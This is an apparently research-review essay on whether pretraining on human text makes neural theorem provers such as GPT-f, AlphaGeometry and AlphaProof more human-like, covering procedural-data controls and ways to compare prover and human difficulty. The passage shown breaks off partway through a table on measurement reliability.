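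Polu and Sutskever thought text pretraining helped because the model learned features useful for formal reasoning, though they conceded that most of these might be shallow and syntactic. They suggested that some features went deeper, since WebMath did slightly better than code alone. It did so at both sizes, but with one score per condition and no repeated training runs, this is weak evidence.

CommonCrawl could also have included proofs of the test theorems, because Metamath's library is available as web pages. Such a leak would have helped only the pretrained networks.

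GPT-f also improved by training on its own successful proofs. Two rounds of this, together with learning to estimate which goals were provable, raised the large WebMath network from 42.56% to 47.21%. But Polu and Sutskever report these rounds only for networks pretrained on WebMath, so their experiment can't show whether a network without text pretraining would have caught up, which is the question on which the inheritance and acceleration views differ.

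### AlphaGeometry2: a head start that disappeared

Chervonyi and colleagues got a different result with AlphaGeometry2, which, like its predecessor, divides the work between a language model and a symbolic engine. They trained one 3.3-billion-parameter language model from random weights on machine-generated geometry theorems. They then took a Gemini model of the same size, already trained on public mathematical datasets, and trained it on the same geometry data.

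The pretrained network began with a lower loss, meaning it predicted the training proofs better. After about 200 billion tokens of geometry, the two networks had the same loss. They performed about equally well on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024.

Parity on those 50 problems is limited evidence that pretraining makes no difference, because the networks could have differed on only 28 of them. The symbolic engine solves 16 without any language model, and six more can't be expressed in AlphaGeometry2's notation. The pretrained network also did no better than smaller networks, and a test that doesn't separate large networks from small ones could easily miss a modest effect of pretraining. The loss curves are more persuasive, although they measure how well the networks predict machine-generated proofs, not how well they solve Olympiad problems.

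Chervonyi and colleagues report that the two networks proposed "slightly different" auxiliary points and that using them together helped. In the full system, several searches run at once with different models. When a proposed point fails to give a proof, the search saves any new facts about the original problem, and the other searches can use them. The full system solved 42 of the 50 problems, against 38 for a single search.

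The different proposals may not come from human mathematics in the pretraining text. Chervonyi and colleagues also trained a network from random weights on diagrams as well as text, and it too proposed slightly different points and improved the combined system. Perhaps any change in training has this effect, even a new set of random initial weights. They did not test this by measuring how much two networks without text pretraining differ from each other. The gain from 38 to 42 can't be attributed to pretraining alone either, since the full system also used several search strategies and networks of different sizes. Experts find some of AlphaGeometry2's proofs very unlike human ones, but there is no report of whether this depends on pretraining.

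### Does plentiful formal data replace text?

The most obvious difference between the experiments is the amount of formal data. GPT-f learned from about 1 billion tokens, drawn mostly from a library of 38,000 theorems. AlphaGeometry2 learned from about 300 million theorems, nearly 8,000 times as many. Perhaps a network with enough formal proofs can learn from them what it would otherwise learn from text.

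A simple model shows how quickly the benefit might fade. Suppose that a prover's performance rises with the logarithm of the useful data it has seen, and that text pretraining is worth T extra tokens of formal data. With D tokens of real formal data, the gain from text is proportional to

log(D + T) − log(D) = log(1 + T/D).

If T is 10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain with 1 billion formal tokens is log(11), or about 2.4 using natural logarithms. With 200 billion it is log(1.05), or about 0.05, roughly fifty times smaller. In this model the benefit never reaches zero, but an experiment with 50 test problems could not detect one this small.

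Network size does not explain the disagreement. Text helped the larger GPT-f network more, so if only size mattered, AlphaGeometry2's much larger network should have gained a great deal. Human text may help less in geometry because of the subject itself. Olympiad geometry uses a small vocabulary and a few kinds of fact, and the symbolic engine does most of the deduction, whereas GPT-f had to write every step of proofs from many areas of mathematics. An experiment would need to vary the amount of formal data and keep the subject fixed to separate the effects of the two.

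In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) came close to training such a pair of provers in Lean. They had relatively few human tactics to train on, so they extracted extra training tasks from the underlying proof objects, such as predicting the next lemma or filling in a missing part of a proof. They also compared networks pretrained on general English with networks also pretrained on WebMath. The table shows these networks' loss in predicting the tactics in held-out human proofs (lower is better).

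| Formal training data | English only | English and WebMath | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 1.59 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Tactics, next lemmas and whole proof terms | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Tactics and the other extracted exercises | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Tactics and all extracted exercises | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.16 |

Extra formal data removed more than two-thirds of the benefit of mathematical text, as the hypothesis predicts. But even in the row with the smallest difference, the network with WebMath proved 46.0% of 3,071 test theorems, while the one without it proved 40.4%, or about 170 fewer. The difference didn't shrink steadily, since it was larger with all the exercises than with some of them. The exercises came from proofs already in the library, so they gave the network more practice on the same mathematics but no new theorems.

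Every network had been pretrained on English text, so Han and colleagues measured the value of adding mathematical text to general text, rather than the value of pretraining on text at all. A prover with no text pretraining might have been much further behind.

*Magnushammer* provides similar evidence from Isabelle, for the narrower task of choosing which known facts to use in a proof. A pretrained network needed only about 4,000 examples, 0.1% of the full dataset, to outperform Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard tool for the task. The effect of pretraining diminished as the training data grew, but pretrained networks still did better in a comparison of networks of different sizes. It therefore looks well supported that the benefit of pretraining shrinks with more training data, but its complete disappearance has been reported only for AlphaGeometry2.

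The choice of text matters too. Lample and colleagues saw large gains in their prover from pretraining on 6 billion tokens of mathematics papers, and the papers alone worked better than a mixture with code, web pages and Math StackExchange. An experimenter who chose the mixture would have underestimated how much human text can help.

Human-written formal data in Lean is still scarce by these standards. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) reports that the training set for ReProver, an earlier Lean prover, contained 112,000 theorems but only 57 million tokens. If two provers were trained on human Lean proofs and only one had been pretrained on text, they would therefore probably differ greatly in strength, and an experimenter would have to adjust for this before comparing difficulty or style. Adding millions of machine-generated proofs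 would narrow the gap, but human work would then make up a smaller share of both provers' training data.

Recent ablations mostly test additions to models already pretrained on large amounts of text. *daVinci-Prover*, for instance, reports that an additional training stage improved provers built on two sizes of the language model Qwen3.5, especially on harder problems. The versions with and without this stage both started from the pretrained model. Starting there is sensible for building a strong prover, since one without text pretraining would be expensive to train and probably weaker. There appears to be no ablation of text pretraining for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

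### What nobody has measured

Neither the GPT-f team nor the AlphaGeometry2 team tested whether pretraining on text made their provers more like people. They didn't compare the problems the networks failed on with the problems people find hard, or ask whether the pretrained networks' proofs looked more human.

The closest thing to such a measurement is the loss on human proofs. When GPT-f's larger network was pretrained on WebMath, its average loss per token on held-out proofs from the Metamath library was about 40% lower than without text pretraining, so it was better at predicting what the library's human authors had written. But much of a Metamath step follows mechanically from the rest, so some of the gain may come from better syntax. A stronger prover should also be better at predicting correct steps, whoever wrote them. Han and colleagues' losses have the same weakness. AlphaGeometry2's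 loss curves don't measure how well it predicts human proofs, because the proofs were generated by a machine.

No published study appears to have run the whole comparison, from training a matched pair of provers to measuring their difficulty profiles and proof styles. It need not take much computing. NanoProof's pipeline is public, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors and two more machines that ran Lean. Ten such runs, five with text pretraining and five without, would take about 19 days one after another, plus the time for supervised training. The main risk is that, after supervised training on proof steps from Mathlib, the provers without text pretraining would still be too weak to learn much from their own attempts. A short trial of the supervised stage would reveal this early, and the experimenter could then add machine-generated proofs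 to the training data for both groups.

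## Separating the effect of human text from the effect of any pretraining

Comparing a matched pair of provers measures the total effect of text pretraining, but text changes a network in two ways. The network learns human content, such as theorems, explanations and habits of argument. It also learns general skills that have little to do with people, such as copying a string from earlier in its input, matching closing brackets to opening ones, and tracking what each variable stands for. A network with random weights starts without these skills and needs them to write valid tactics. If the text-pretrained prover does better, general skills might explain all of the difference.

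Pretraining of any kind could also make a prover look more human. Suppose the prover without text pretraining often garbles long expressions when it copies them. It will fail on problems with long statements, including some that people find easy. Any pretraining that fixes the copying will remove those failures and bring the prover's difficulty profile closer to the human one, even if the prover has learned no human way of reasoning.

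A third prover can separate the two effects. It gets pretraining on data with no human content, then the same formal training as the others. Let R, C and T be the scores of the provers that start from random weights, from this control data and from text. Then

T − R = (C − R) + (T − C).

C − R is the benefit of pretraining without human content, and T − C is the further benefit of human text. If text also teaches general skills that the control data don't, T − C overstates the value of human content. The same subtraction works for a measure of how closely a prover's failures resemble people's.

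The control data should come from an explicit algorithm, because a language model's output would reintroduce the influence of human text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call data generated by explicit algorithms "procedural" and use "synthetic" only for the output of trained models.

### Substituting random symbols

The control closest to theorem proving is still an early one, *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021). *LIME* uses puzzles with three parts. The rule is a random string such as A \* A + B = C. The case gives a substitution for each capital letter, such as a for A, b for B and d + e for C. The result is the string after substitution, a \* a + b = d + e. The network sees two parts and has to produce the third. The program that generates the puzzles picks new symbols for each one, so the network can learn how substitution works but not what "+"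 means.

About two hours of this on one graphics processor helped considerably on two tasks. Exact answers rose from 20.4% to 26.9% for filling in a missing statement in an Isabelle proof, and from 15.8% to 29.8% for predicting the next lemma in a Lean proof, using only lemmas absent from the training data. The gain in predicting Metamath steps was small, from 67.7% to 69.1%.

These tests require only one step of a proof, and the correct answer is whatever the human author wrote. Pretraining on meaningless strings can evidently make a network much better at predicting human proofs. This makes GPT-f's lower loss on human proofs after text pretraining weaker evidence that it learned human habits, since general skills could also have lowered the loss.

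Wu, Rabe and colleagues also tried pretraining on English-to-German translation, with 40 times as much computation. Accuracy on the Isabelle task fell to 17.2%, lower than that of the network with no pretraining. This result does not show that human text is useless for proving.

Translation has little to do with mathematics, and the team discarded the network's embeddings, which store what it has learned about individual tokens. GPT-f, by contrast, gained a great deal from web pages and mathematical writing. The *LIME* experiments therefore show that C − R can be large in proving tasks, but they do not provide a fair value of T to compare it with.

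### How much simple tasks recover

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, did measure all three quantities, though not for theorem proving. They used a 60-million-parameter network and six tasks, including summarising news, answering questions about a passage and translating Java code into C#. For each task they calculated the share of text's benefit that the control recovered:

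(C − R) / (T − R).

In code translation, for example, the network scored 57.0 when trained from random weights, 59.0 after pretraining on LIME and 61.6 after pretraining on text. The 2.0-point gain from LIME was therefore about 43% of the 4.6-point gain from text. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Starting point | Share of text's benefit recovered |
|---|---|
| LIME | 67% |
| Deleting repeated symbols ("Set") | 65% |
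| Matching brackets | 49% |
| Copying the input | 46% |
| New random weights, scaled like those of a pretrained network | 39% |

The last row is the most surprising. The team took a network pretrained on Set, kept only the mean and standard deviation of each group of weights, and drew new random weights to match. This destroys whatever the network had learned about deleting symbols, yet starting from the new weights still gave more than a third of the benefit of pretraining on text. The usual random weights were apparently a poor starting point for training. Anyone training a prover without text should therefore tune the scale of its initial weights, or the comparison will credit human text with gains that come from better-scaled weights.

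The scale of the pretrained weights doesn't explain all of the benefit of pretraining. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a procedurally pretrained network, which preserves their sizes, accuracy on simple algorithmic tasks dropped sharply. They used different networks and tasks, so the importance of scale probably depends on both.

Pretraining on text also beat every control on two tasks where language seems irrelevant: translating code and predicting which chemicals would react to form a given product. Just 10,000 steps of pretraining on Wikipedia recovered 77% of the benefit of full text pretraining, more than LIME did in 30,000. Text may teach general skills that the simple control tasks miss, so the remaining third of the benefit doesn't isolate the effect of human content.

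### Brackets, automata and derivations

In most work from 2025 and 2026, researchers train larger networks briefly on procedural data and then on ordinary text or code. Because every network in these experiments is eventually trained on human data, the results don't show what share of text's benefit procedural data would recover alone. They are still useful for choosing a control, because they show which generators produce data that gives networks transferable skills.

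In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) got the best results by training models, before any text, on strings like `([{])}`, in which every bracket closes but pairs may cross. After this training, a network of 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on text as without it. Random strings made the loss worse, so not all pretraining helps. Jiang and colleagues found that training a small network on nested brackets raised its accuracy at retrieving one of 30 stored values from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols within the best training sequences removed the benefit.

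Cellular automata look even less like language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) filled a 12 × 12 grid with random digits and repeatedly updated each cell according to its neighbours. Each sequence had a new update rule, set by a tiny neural network with random weights, and the language model had to infer the rule from the grids so far. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data led to about 5% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on web text than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of human text. It also lowered perplexity on mathematical web pages by 4–5% compared with no warm-up. Problem solving improved modestly, with success within 32 attempts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rising from 36.6% to 37.9%.

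*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with networks of up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion, a warm-up on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points and one on cellular automata raised it by 1.2, while an equally long warm-up on ordinary text added about 0.2. Brackets improved the networks' ability to find and repeat earlier words much more reliably than they improved grammar, which suggests that the good generators have this benefit in common. A prover needs that ability whenever it cites a hypothesis by name.

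Set, which had recovered 65% of text's benefit in the 2022 experiments, lowered the average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set only requires a running record of which symbols have appeared, not the ability to find a particular one. An experimenter who chose Set as the only control could get a very low C and attribute the difference to human text. The benefit of brackets fell to 0.2 points when the later training data contained only code and mathematics. Brackets might therefore do little for a control prover, whose later training is entirely formal, although most of the benchmarks tested reading and general knowledge.

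Formal derivations resemble proofs much more closely. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, collected 247 rules of inference, such as "from P → Q and P, conclude Q". Their program starts from a goal, applies rules backwards to find premises that would imply it, and renames the symbols at random. The network then learns to predict the next step of the derivation. After training on a further 100 billion tokens of text, it averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3% for a network warmed up on brackets and 77.3% for one with no warm-up. The team kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up network had reached 80%, which may exaggerate the benefit of warming up.

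For a prover, this resemblance is also a drawback. Derivations teach general skills, but they also give the control prover practice at proving that the text-pretrained prover doesn't get. If the control prover then caught up, we would learn that formal practice can replace text, but not that text had taught only general skills. The task generators in *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) have a similar problem. They include first-order logic and theorem-matching tasks, and use existing automated provers to check the answers. An experimenter would have to remove the tasks that use English, and *Reasoning Core* tests the generators only in mixtures with human text.

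### Code as a partial control

Pretraining on code removes most ordinary prose, but code is still human writing. Comments explain what a program is for, and names such as `isSorted` carry meaning. An experimenter can delete the comments and replace the names with placeholders, but the algorithms still reflect how programmers break up problems.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) made such changes one at a time to 120,000 programming examples and trained language models on each version. Damaging the code's structure generally hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, particularly on mathematics and coding tasks. This suggests that much of code's value doesn't depend on the English in it. But all the models had already been pretrained on text, and a language model had written the code, so the experiment doesn't show how stripped code would affect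 a network with random weights. GPT-f's code condition has the same limitation, because those networks were trained on web pages first.

### AlphaGeometry's synthetic pretraining

In theorem proving, AlphaGeometry's "pretraining" used machine-generated geometry proofs and no human text, yet it raised the number of Olympiad problems solved from 21 to 25 out of 30.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that a language model that has learned to predict the symbolic engine's deductions is better at proposing points the engine can use. The symbolic engine alone solved 14 problems. When GPT-4, a language model trained on a vast amount of human text, proposed the points instead, the total was only 15. (GPT-4 had instructions and examples but no training on this task.)

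Longer training may account for some of the four-problem gain, since the pretrained network trained for 11 million steps in all and the other for 1 million. The test is also small enough that the gain could be due to chance. If the two versions differed on just four problems and pretraining did nothing, all four would favour the pretrained version one time in 16. The pretraining data were geometry proofs in the system's own notation, so the gain may also come from knowledge of geometry rather than from general skills like copying. The ablation shows that a benefit from pretraining need not come from human text, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-f's benefit did.

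### Do generators contain human reasoning?

A procedural corpus is arguably not free of human content, because people design the generators. Peirce's account of reasoning inspired LIME, linguists' theories of grammar guided the choice of bracket languages, and the 247 inference rules include Aristotelian syllogisms. Researchers also select generators by how well they work. Lee and colleagues found that simpler automata worked better for code and more complex ones for mathematics, and choosing between them on that basis tunes the data to human writing.

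The objection is strongest when the generator's rules are themselves mathematical, as with AlphaGeometry's built-in centroids and excentres. But Trinh and colleagues found that most of AlphaGeometry's generated theorems lacked the symmetry typical of theorems people discover, so a generator built from human concepts doesn't necessarily reproduce human taste in theorems.

Humans have much less influence on data generated from brackets and automata. A 2,000-character generator holds at most 16,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and random numbers supply the rest of the data. That is far too little to encode mathematicians' habits in any detail. It is enough to encode a simple preference, such as working backwards from the goal, but there is no obvious way to express one in a program that only opens and closes brackets. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) goes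 further by repeatedly passing random noise through randomly chosen computations, so people choose little more than the kind of computation.

Any human habits that reach the control prover would make it more like the text-pretrained prover and shrink the measured difference between them. They therefore could not explain a clear difference, but they would make a finding of no difference harder to interpret. Using two unrelated generators would help, because if provers pretrained on brackets and on automata both differ from the text-pretrained prover by about the same amount, the details of either generator are unlikely to be the cause.

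### Choosing the provers

A practical experiment could use four provers that differ only in their pretraining: none, procedural data, code without comments or meaningful names, and human text.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Procedural data against none | General skills from the generator, and better-scaled weights |
| Stripped code against procedural data | The human structure of programs, and general skills the generator missed |
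| Human text against stripped code | Prose, meaningful names and mathematical explanation |
| Human text against procedural data | Human content of all kinds, and general skills the generator missed |
| Human text against none | The total effect of text pretraining |

It is fairer to tune the number of pretraining tokens for each corpus on a separate set of problems than to give every prover the same number. Hu and colleagues found that bracket data helped up to a point and then did harm, and that crossing brackets gave their best results after only 500 training steps. Training the control prover on as many tokens as the text-pretrained one would probably weaken it and exaggerate the value of human text.

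The symbols in procedural data don't correspond to words or Lean commands, so the control prover has to start formal training with new embeddings. Giving the text-pretrained prover new embeddings would treat the two alike, but would discard some of what it learned from human text. Training it once with new embeddings and once with its original ones would show how much this choice matters.

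## Comparing what provers find hard with what people find hard

Comparing difficulty requires two numbers for each test problem, one for how hard people find it and one for how hard the prover finds it. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement, compares how the two sets of numbers order the problems. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the inheritance view is right, the correlation with people should be higher for a text-pretrained prover than for its counterparts trained without text.

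### Difficulty for people

Examiners at the International Mathematical Olympiad mark each problem from 0 to 7, and the mean mark measures difficulty for some of the world's best school-age problem solvers. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, so a low mean on the third problem partly reflects a lack of time. The mean also doesn't show how the marks were spread. A mean of 3.5 could come from half the contestants solving the problem and half scoring 0, or from nearly everyone scoring 3 or 4. A prover gets no credit for half a proof, so the share of contestants with full marks is probably a better comparison with a prover's results.

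The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) test many more students on easier, multiple-choice problems. A raw success rate depends on who took the test, and item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to separate the problem from the students. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a student of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

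Suppose 20% of a group with ability 0 solve one problem, and 40% of a stronger group with ability 1 solve another. Both problems then have a difficulty of about 1.4, even though one success rate is twice the other. Guessing complicates this, because on a question with five options, a fifth of students will pick the right one even if none of them can solve the problem. More elaborate versions of the model allow for this. Students also need only the right answer, which they can sometimes spot from a few small cases, while a prover has to prove that the answer is correct.

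Experts can rate the difficulty of problems directly. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on the MOHS ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US Olympiad team. The ratings run from 5 for the easiest Olympiad problems to 50 for the hardest. They don't depend on time pressure or how strong the contestants were that year, but they are one person's opinion, and someone who knows the solution may misjudge how hard it was to find.

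AoPS ratings, named after the website Art of Problem Solving, put problems from many competitions on one scale. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use a language model to assign AoPS levels, and the levels in DeepMath, the problem collection it used, appear to come from such a method. This makes it easier to rate thousands of problems, but if a language model rated the problems and other language models attempted them, some of the agreement between the ratings and the results may reflect what language models find hard rather than what people do.

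Another approach is to ask people how hard a problem looks. In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with some college mathematics thought about each problem for at least a minute and then rated its difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models gave ratings on the same scale, and their agreement with people varied considerably between model families. This tests whether a model can predict how hard people think a problem is. A model could do that perfectly and still fail on a completely different set of problems from those people rate as hard.

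### Contamination and new contests

If the training data contains solutions to test problems, the comparison could be distorted in either direction. Famous hard problems are discussed a lot online, so leaked solutions might help a text-pretrained prover succeed where people fail, which would make it look less human. If easy problems appear more often, in textbooks and homework forums, leaks would make it look more human. Natural-language solutions can leak only to provers trained on text, so the error doesn't cancel out between matched provers.

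Training without human text doesn't entirely remove the problem. Trinh and colleagues found none of their 30 Olympiad problems among AlphaGeometry's generated theorems, but they did find nearly 20 from a larger collection of 231, which consists mainly of moderately difficult problems and well-known theorems. Random generation presumably produces simple theorems more often than complicated ones, so a prover trained on the results gets more practice on the sort of theorem people find easy. It may therefore find similar theorems hard to those people do, even without training on human text.

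A contest held after training is the safest test. Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings before the organisers released the 2024 Olympiad problems. For tests on older problems, they filtered the material they translated into Lean to remove documents that closely resembled any test problem.

But an Olympiad has only six problems, and some years provide very little evidence. In 2025, Chen rated the difficulty of five problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Epoch AI reports that experimental language models from Google and OpenAI both solved the five and missed the sixth. Even if difficulty for models had nothing to do with difficulty for people, a model that missed only one problem would have a one in six chance of missing the one Chen rated hardest.

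Anyone training a matched pair of provers can get more clean test problems by using older text. Using only text collected before 2016 would leave all 60 problems from the 2016 to 2025 Olympiads for testing, provided the formal training data exclude them too. However, there would be less text to train on.

### Formal versions that change the difficulty

A prover attempts the formal version of a problem, which can be much easier or harder than the version people attempted. Many contest problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, but a Lean statement must include an answer before it can be proved. Whoever fills in that answer does part of the contestants' work. For the last problem of 2025, Epoch AI infers that no language model found even the right answer, so a formal version that included it would have removed a step that none of them could do.

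Supplying the answer helps a prover more on some problems than on others. In ten-minute searches at the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof refuted 99% of Gemini's wrong answers to Problem 1 but only 7% of those to Problem 6, so supplying the answers would have saved it much more work on Problem 6.

Translation can also weaken a problem. A 2004 Olympiad problem asks for a proof that a point lies between two others, but AlphaGeometry had to prove only that the three points are on one line. Worse, some translations contain outright mistakes. Hubert and colleagues found false statements in MiniF2F, which no prover can prove, and statements with contradictory hypotheses, from which any conclusion follows. A prover may prove the contradictory ones in a line or two, however hard the original problems were for people.

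Combinatorics problems often become harder when formalised, because they tend to describe arrangements and processes that people can picture at once but have to define piece by piece in Lean. Problem 5 of the 2024 Olympiad was so awkward to formalise that experts failed to do it within the first day.

Even changes of wording can affect difficulty. Li and colleagues tested language models on problems rewritten with new phrasing, irrelevant details or different numbers, but needing the same depth of reasoning. Accuracy was 11 to 19 percentage points lower than on the originals. The model that rewrote the problems had learned to make them harder for language models, so an ordinary translation into Lean should reduce accuracy less. It would still be sensible to have two people independently formalise a sample of the problems, to check whether the provers do equally well on both versions.

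### Difficulty for a prover

The simplest measure of how hard a problem is for a prover is its solve rate over repeated attempts. A problem it solves in 3 of 32 attempts is harder for it than one it solves in 30. The measure fails when the test is too easy or too hard. With its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved all but one of the 244 MiniF2F test problems, which leaves almost no differences in difficulty to compare with people's.

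The differences reappear with a smaller compute budget, and the budget a problem needs is also a measure of its difficulty. Hubert and colleagues ran AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems with four budgets, measured in time on Google's TPU chips.

| Average computation per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days, with practice on variants of the problem | 53.9% |
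| 500 chip-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% |

These runs would sort the problems into five groups, from about 86 that AlphaProof solved within minutes to about 108 that it never solved. Counting the search steps before the first proof gives a finer ranking. The analysis has to include the unsolved problems, ranked as tied for hardest, because dropping them would lose much of the information about what is hard for the prover. Search steps are comparable only between provers that search in the same way.

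A network's estimate of how many more tactics a proof needs gives a difficulty score, even for unsolved problems. But AlphaProof's network first learned to make this estimate from the human proofs in Mathlib, which might partly explain any match between its scores and how hard people find the problems.

Proof length is easy to collect, but it doesn't measure how hard the proof was to find, because a long calculation can be routine and a three-line proof may depend on a construction that hardly anyone would think of. Tidying also changes the length. After AlphaGeometry finds a proof, a program tries removing every combination of auxiliary points and keeps the smallest proof that still works. AlphaGeometry also reasons in smaller steps than people do, so what a contestant would write in one line may take it several.

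For models that reason in words, the length of the reasoning is a natural counterpart to the time a person takes. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared the length of a model's solution with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. The correlation averaged 0.49 on 500 AMC problems and 0.57 on 500 from HARP, another collection of competition problems. Among problems the model had answered correctly, it averaged 0.59 on AMC and 0.48 on HARP. Length therefore reveals differences in difficulty between problems that a model always solves, even though their solve rates are the same. These figures compare models only with other models. Comparing reasoning length with human solving time requires timing people as they work, because contests publish marks but not the time spent on each problem.

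### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry learned from no human text, yet it found some of the same problems hard as people do. Trinh and colleagues plotted the length of its proofs against contestants' mean marks. Of the 25 problems it solved, the three with the lowest marks, from the Olympiads of 2000, 2015 and 2019, also needed the three longest proofs, and all three proofs used points suggested by the language model. If length and marks were unrelated, the chance of this match would be one in 2,300. Trinh and colleagues may have decided to single out three problems after seeing the plot, which would make the match less surprising, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

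For problems with a mean mark above 3.5, the correlation between marks and proof length was −0.06, which is practically zero. High marks mean easy problems, so the correlation would be negative if the problems people found harder also needed longer proofs from AlphaGeometry. At most 22 problems can have qualified, and with 22, a 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.37, so moderate agreement is still possible. The result is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGeometry's proof lengths match human difficulty only for the very hardest problems.

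Looking at only part of the range of marks also weakens a correlation. If the correlation over all the problems were −0.5, and the easier problems had half the spread in marks, the correlation among them would be about −0.28.

AlphaProof was pretrained on text, but its results at the 2024 Olympiad look less human. It solved Problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the combinatorics problems. Epoch AI points out that it solved a problem with a MOHS difficulty rating of 40 and failed on one rated 35. A single case of solving the harder problem and failing the easier one could easily be an accident, or a flaw in the ratings.

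With its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Comparing these results with contestants' marks would show how much of this gap people share. Hubert and colleagues published results for each problem, so someone could make that comparison.

Some of the gap probably comes from the formal setting. The Gemini model that translated AlphaProof's practice problems correctly translated 81.3% of a sample of algebra problems at the first attempt, but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof may therefore have had much less realistic practice in combinatorics. A study of text pretraining should calculate correlations within each subject, so that a weakness in one subject doesn't dominate the result.

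General language models are trained on far more human text, and they also struggle with some things people find easy. Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad, about lines covering a triangle of points, had a MOHS rating of 5, but no publicly available model solved it when the evaluation project MathArena tested them. People can see that one line must run along a side, and that removing this line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The experimental models that did solve the problem needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. Newer models are much stronger, so individual examples soon become outdated. But people don't learn to picture triangles mainly by reading, and a model trained on their writing may not learn to do this.

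### Language models compared with students and raters

Larger studies compare people with language models that answer questions in ordinary language rather than writing formal proofs. All of these models were pretrained on text, so the studies can show how closely models and people agree on what is hard, but not whether the text caused that agreement.

Li and colleagues gave 2,000 DeepMath problems to 35 models. They report a correlation of −0.52 between AoPS level and the models' mean accuracy at each level, so accuracy tended to fall as the level rose. The exact coefficients they give are consistent with a comparison of ten levels. With ten points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.17, which includes zero. Their problem-by-problem result is more informative. The share of models that failed on a problem correlated with its level at 0.34, and with 2,000 problems the interval is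 about 0.30 to 0.37.

Bao and colleagues made a similar comparison with eight models and two sets of 500 problems. The models' error rate correlated with human difficulty at 0.35 on HARP (interval 0.28 to 0.43) and at 0.54 on AMC problems (0.47 to 0.60). They sorted the problems by difficulty and picked them at even intervals to cover the whole range. A set with a narrower range of difficulty would probably have given lower correlations.

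A comparison with schoolchildren found no agreement. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) obtained results on 114 problems from over 68,000 students, aged 10 to 18, who took the 2024 Kangaroo competition in Catalonia. They tested seven models that can read both text and images. For each model and each of the eight school levels, they calculated the correlation between the model's accuracy and the students' success rate.

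The 56 correlations averaged almost exactly zero, though they ranged from −0.57 to 0.92. Each level had only about 14 problems. With that few problems and no real relationship, 5% of correlations, or about three of the 56, would fall outside the range from −0.53 to 0.53, and four did. The value of 0.92 is too high to be explained by chance alone, but the correlations for the other six models at that level were between −0.20 and 0.38.

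Pictures may explain part of the contrast with the other studies. Students did better on problems with figures than on text-only ones, while the models did worse, which lowers the correlation. This also distorts comparisons between age groups, since tests for younger children contain more figures. The model Kimi-Thinking-2506 would have ranked at the 47th percentile among the youngest students but at the 97th among students three levels higher. That gap mostly reflects difficulty in reading diagrams, which Lean provers don't have to do. Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that models and students may reason in fundamentally different ways, but text-only problems would test this more fairly.

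Written competition problems that are harder for people tend to be harder for language models too, but the match is far from complete. AlphaGeometry can't be used as the comparison for provers trained without human text, because its result concerns only proof length in geometry.

### Noise makes a prover look less human

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between problems. A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0 means nothing else. The correlation we can expect to observe is

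observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for people × reliability for the prover).

If the true correlation is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.9 for people and 0.5 for the prover, the expected measured correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54. For a second prover with the same true correlation but a reliability of 0.9, it is 0.72. The second prover would look much more human only because the experimenter had measured it more reliably.

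A prover's reliability depends largely on the number of attempts. If its true solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then k attempts per problem give a reliability of k/(k + 2), so two attempts give 0.5 and eighteen give 0.9. For a weak prover whose solve rates average 10% and are mostly close to zero, a reasonable model gives k/(k + 10), so reaching 0.9 takes 90 attempts. The table shows the correlation an experimenter would observe for each prover if both had a true correlation of 0.8 with people and the human measure had a reliability of 0.9.

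| Attempts per problem | Prover averaging 50% | Prover averaging 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
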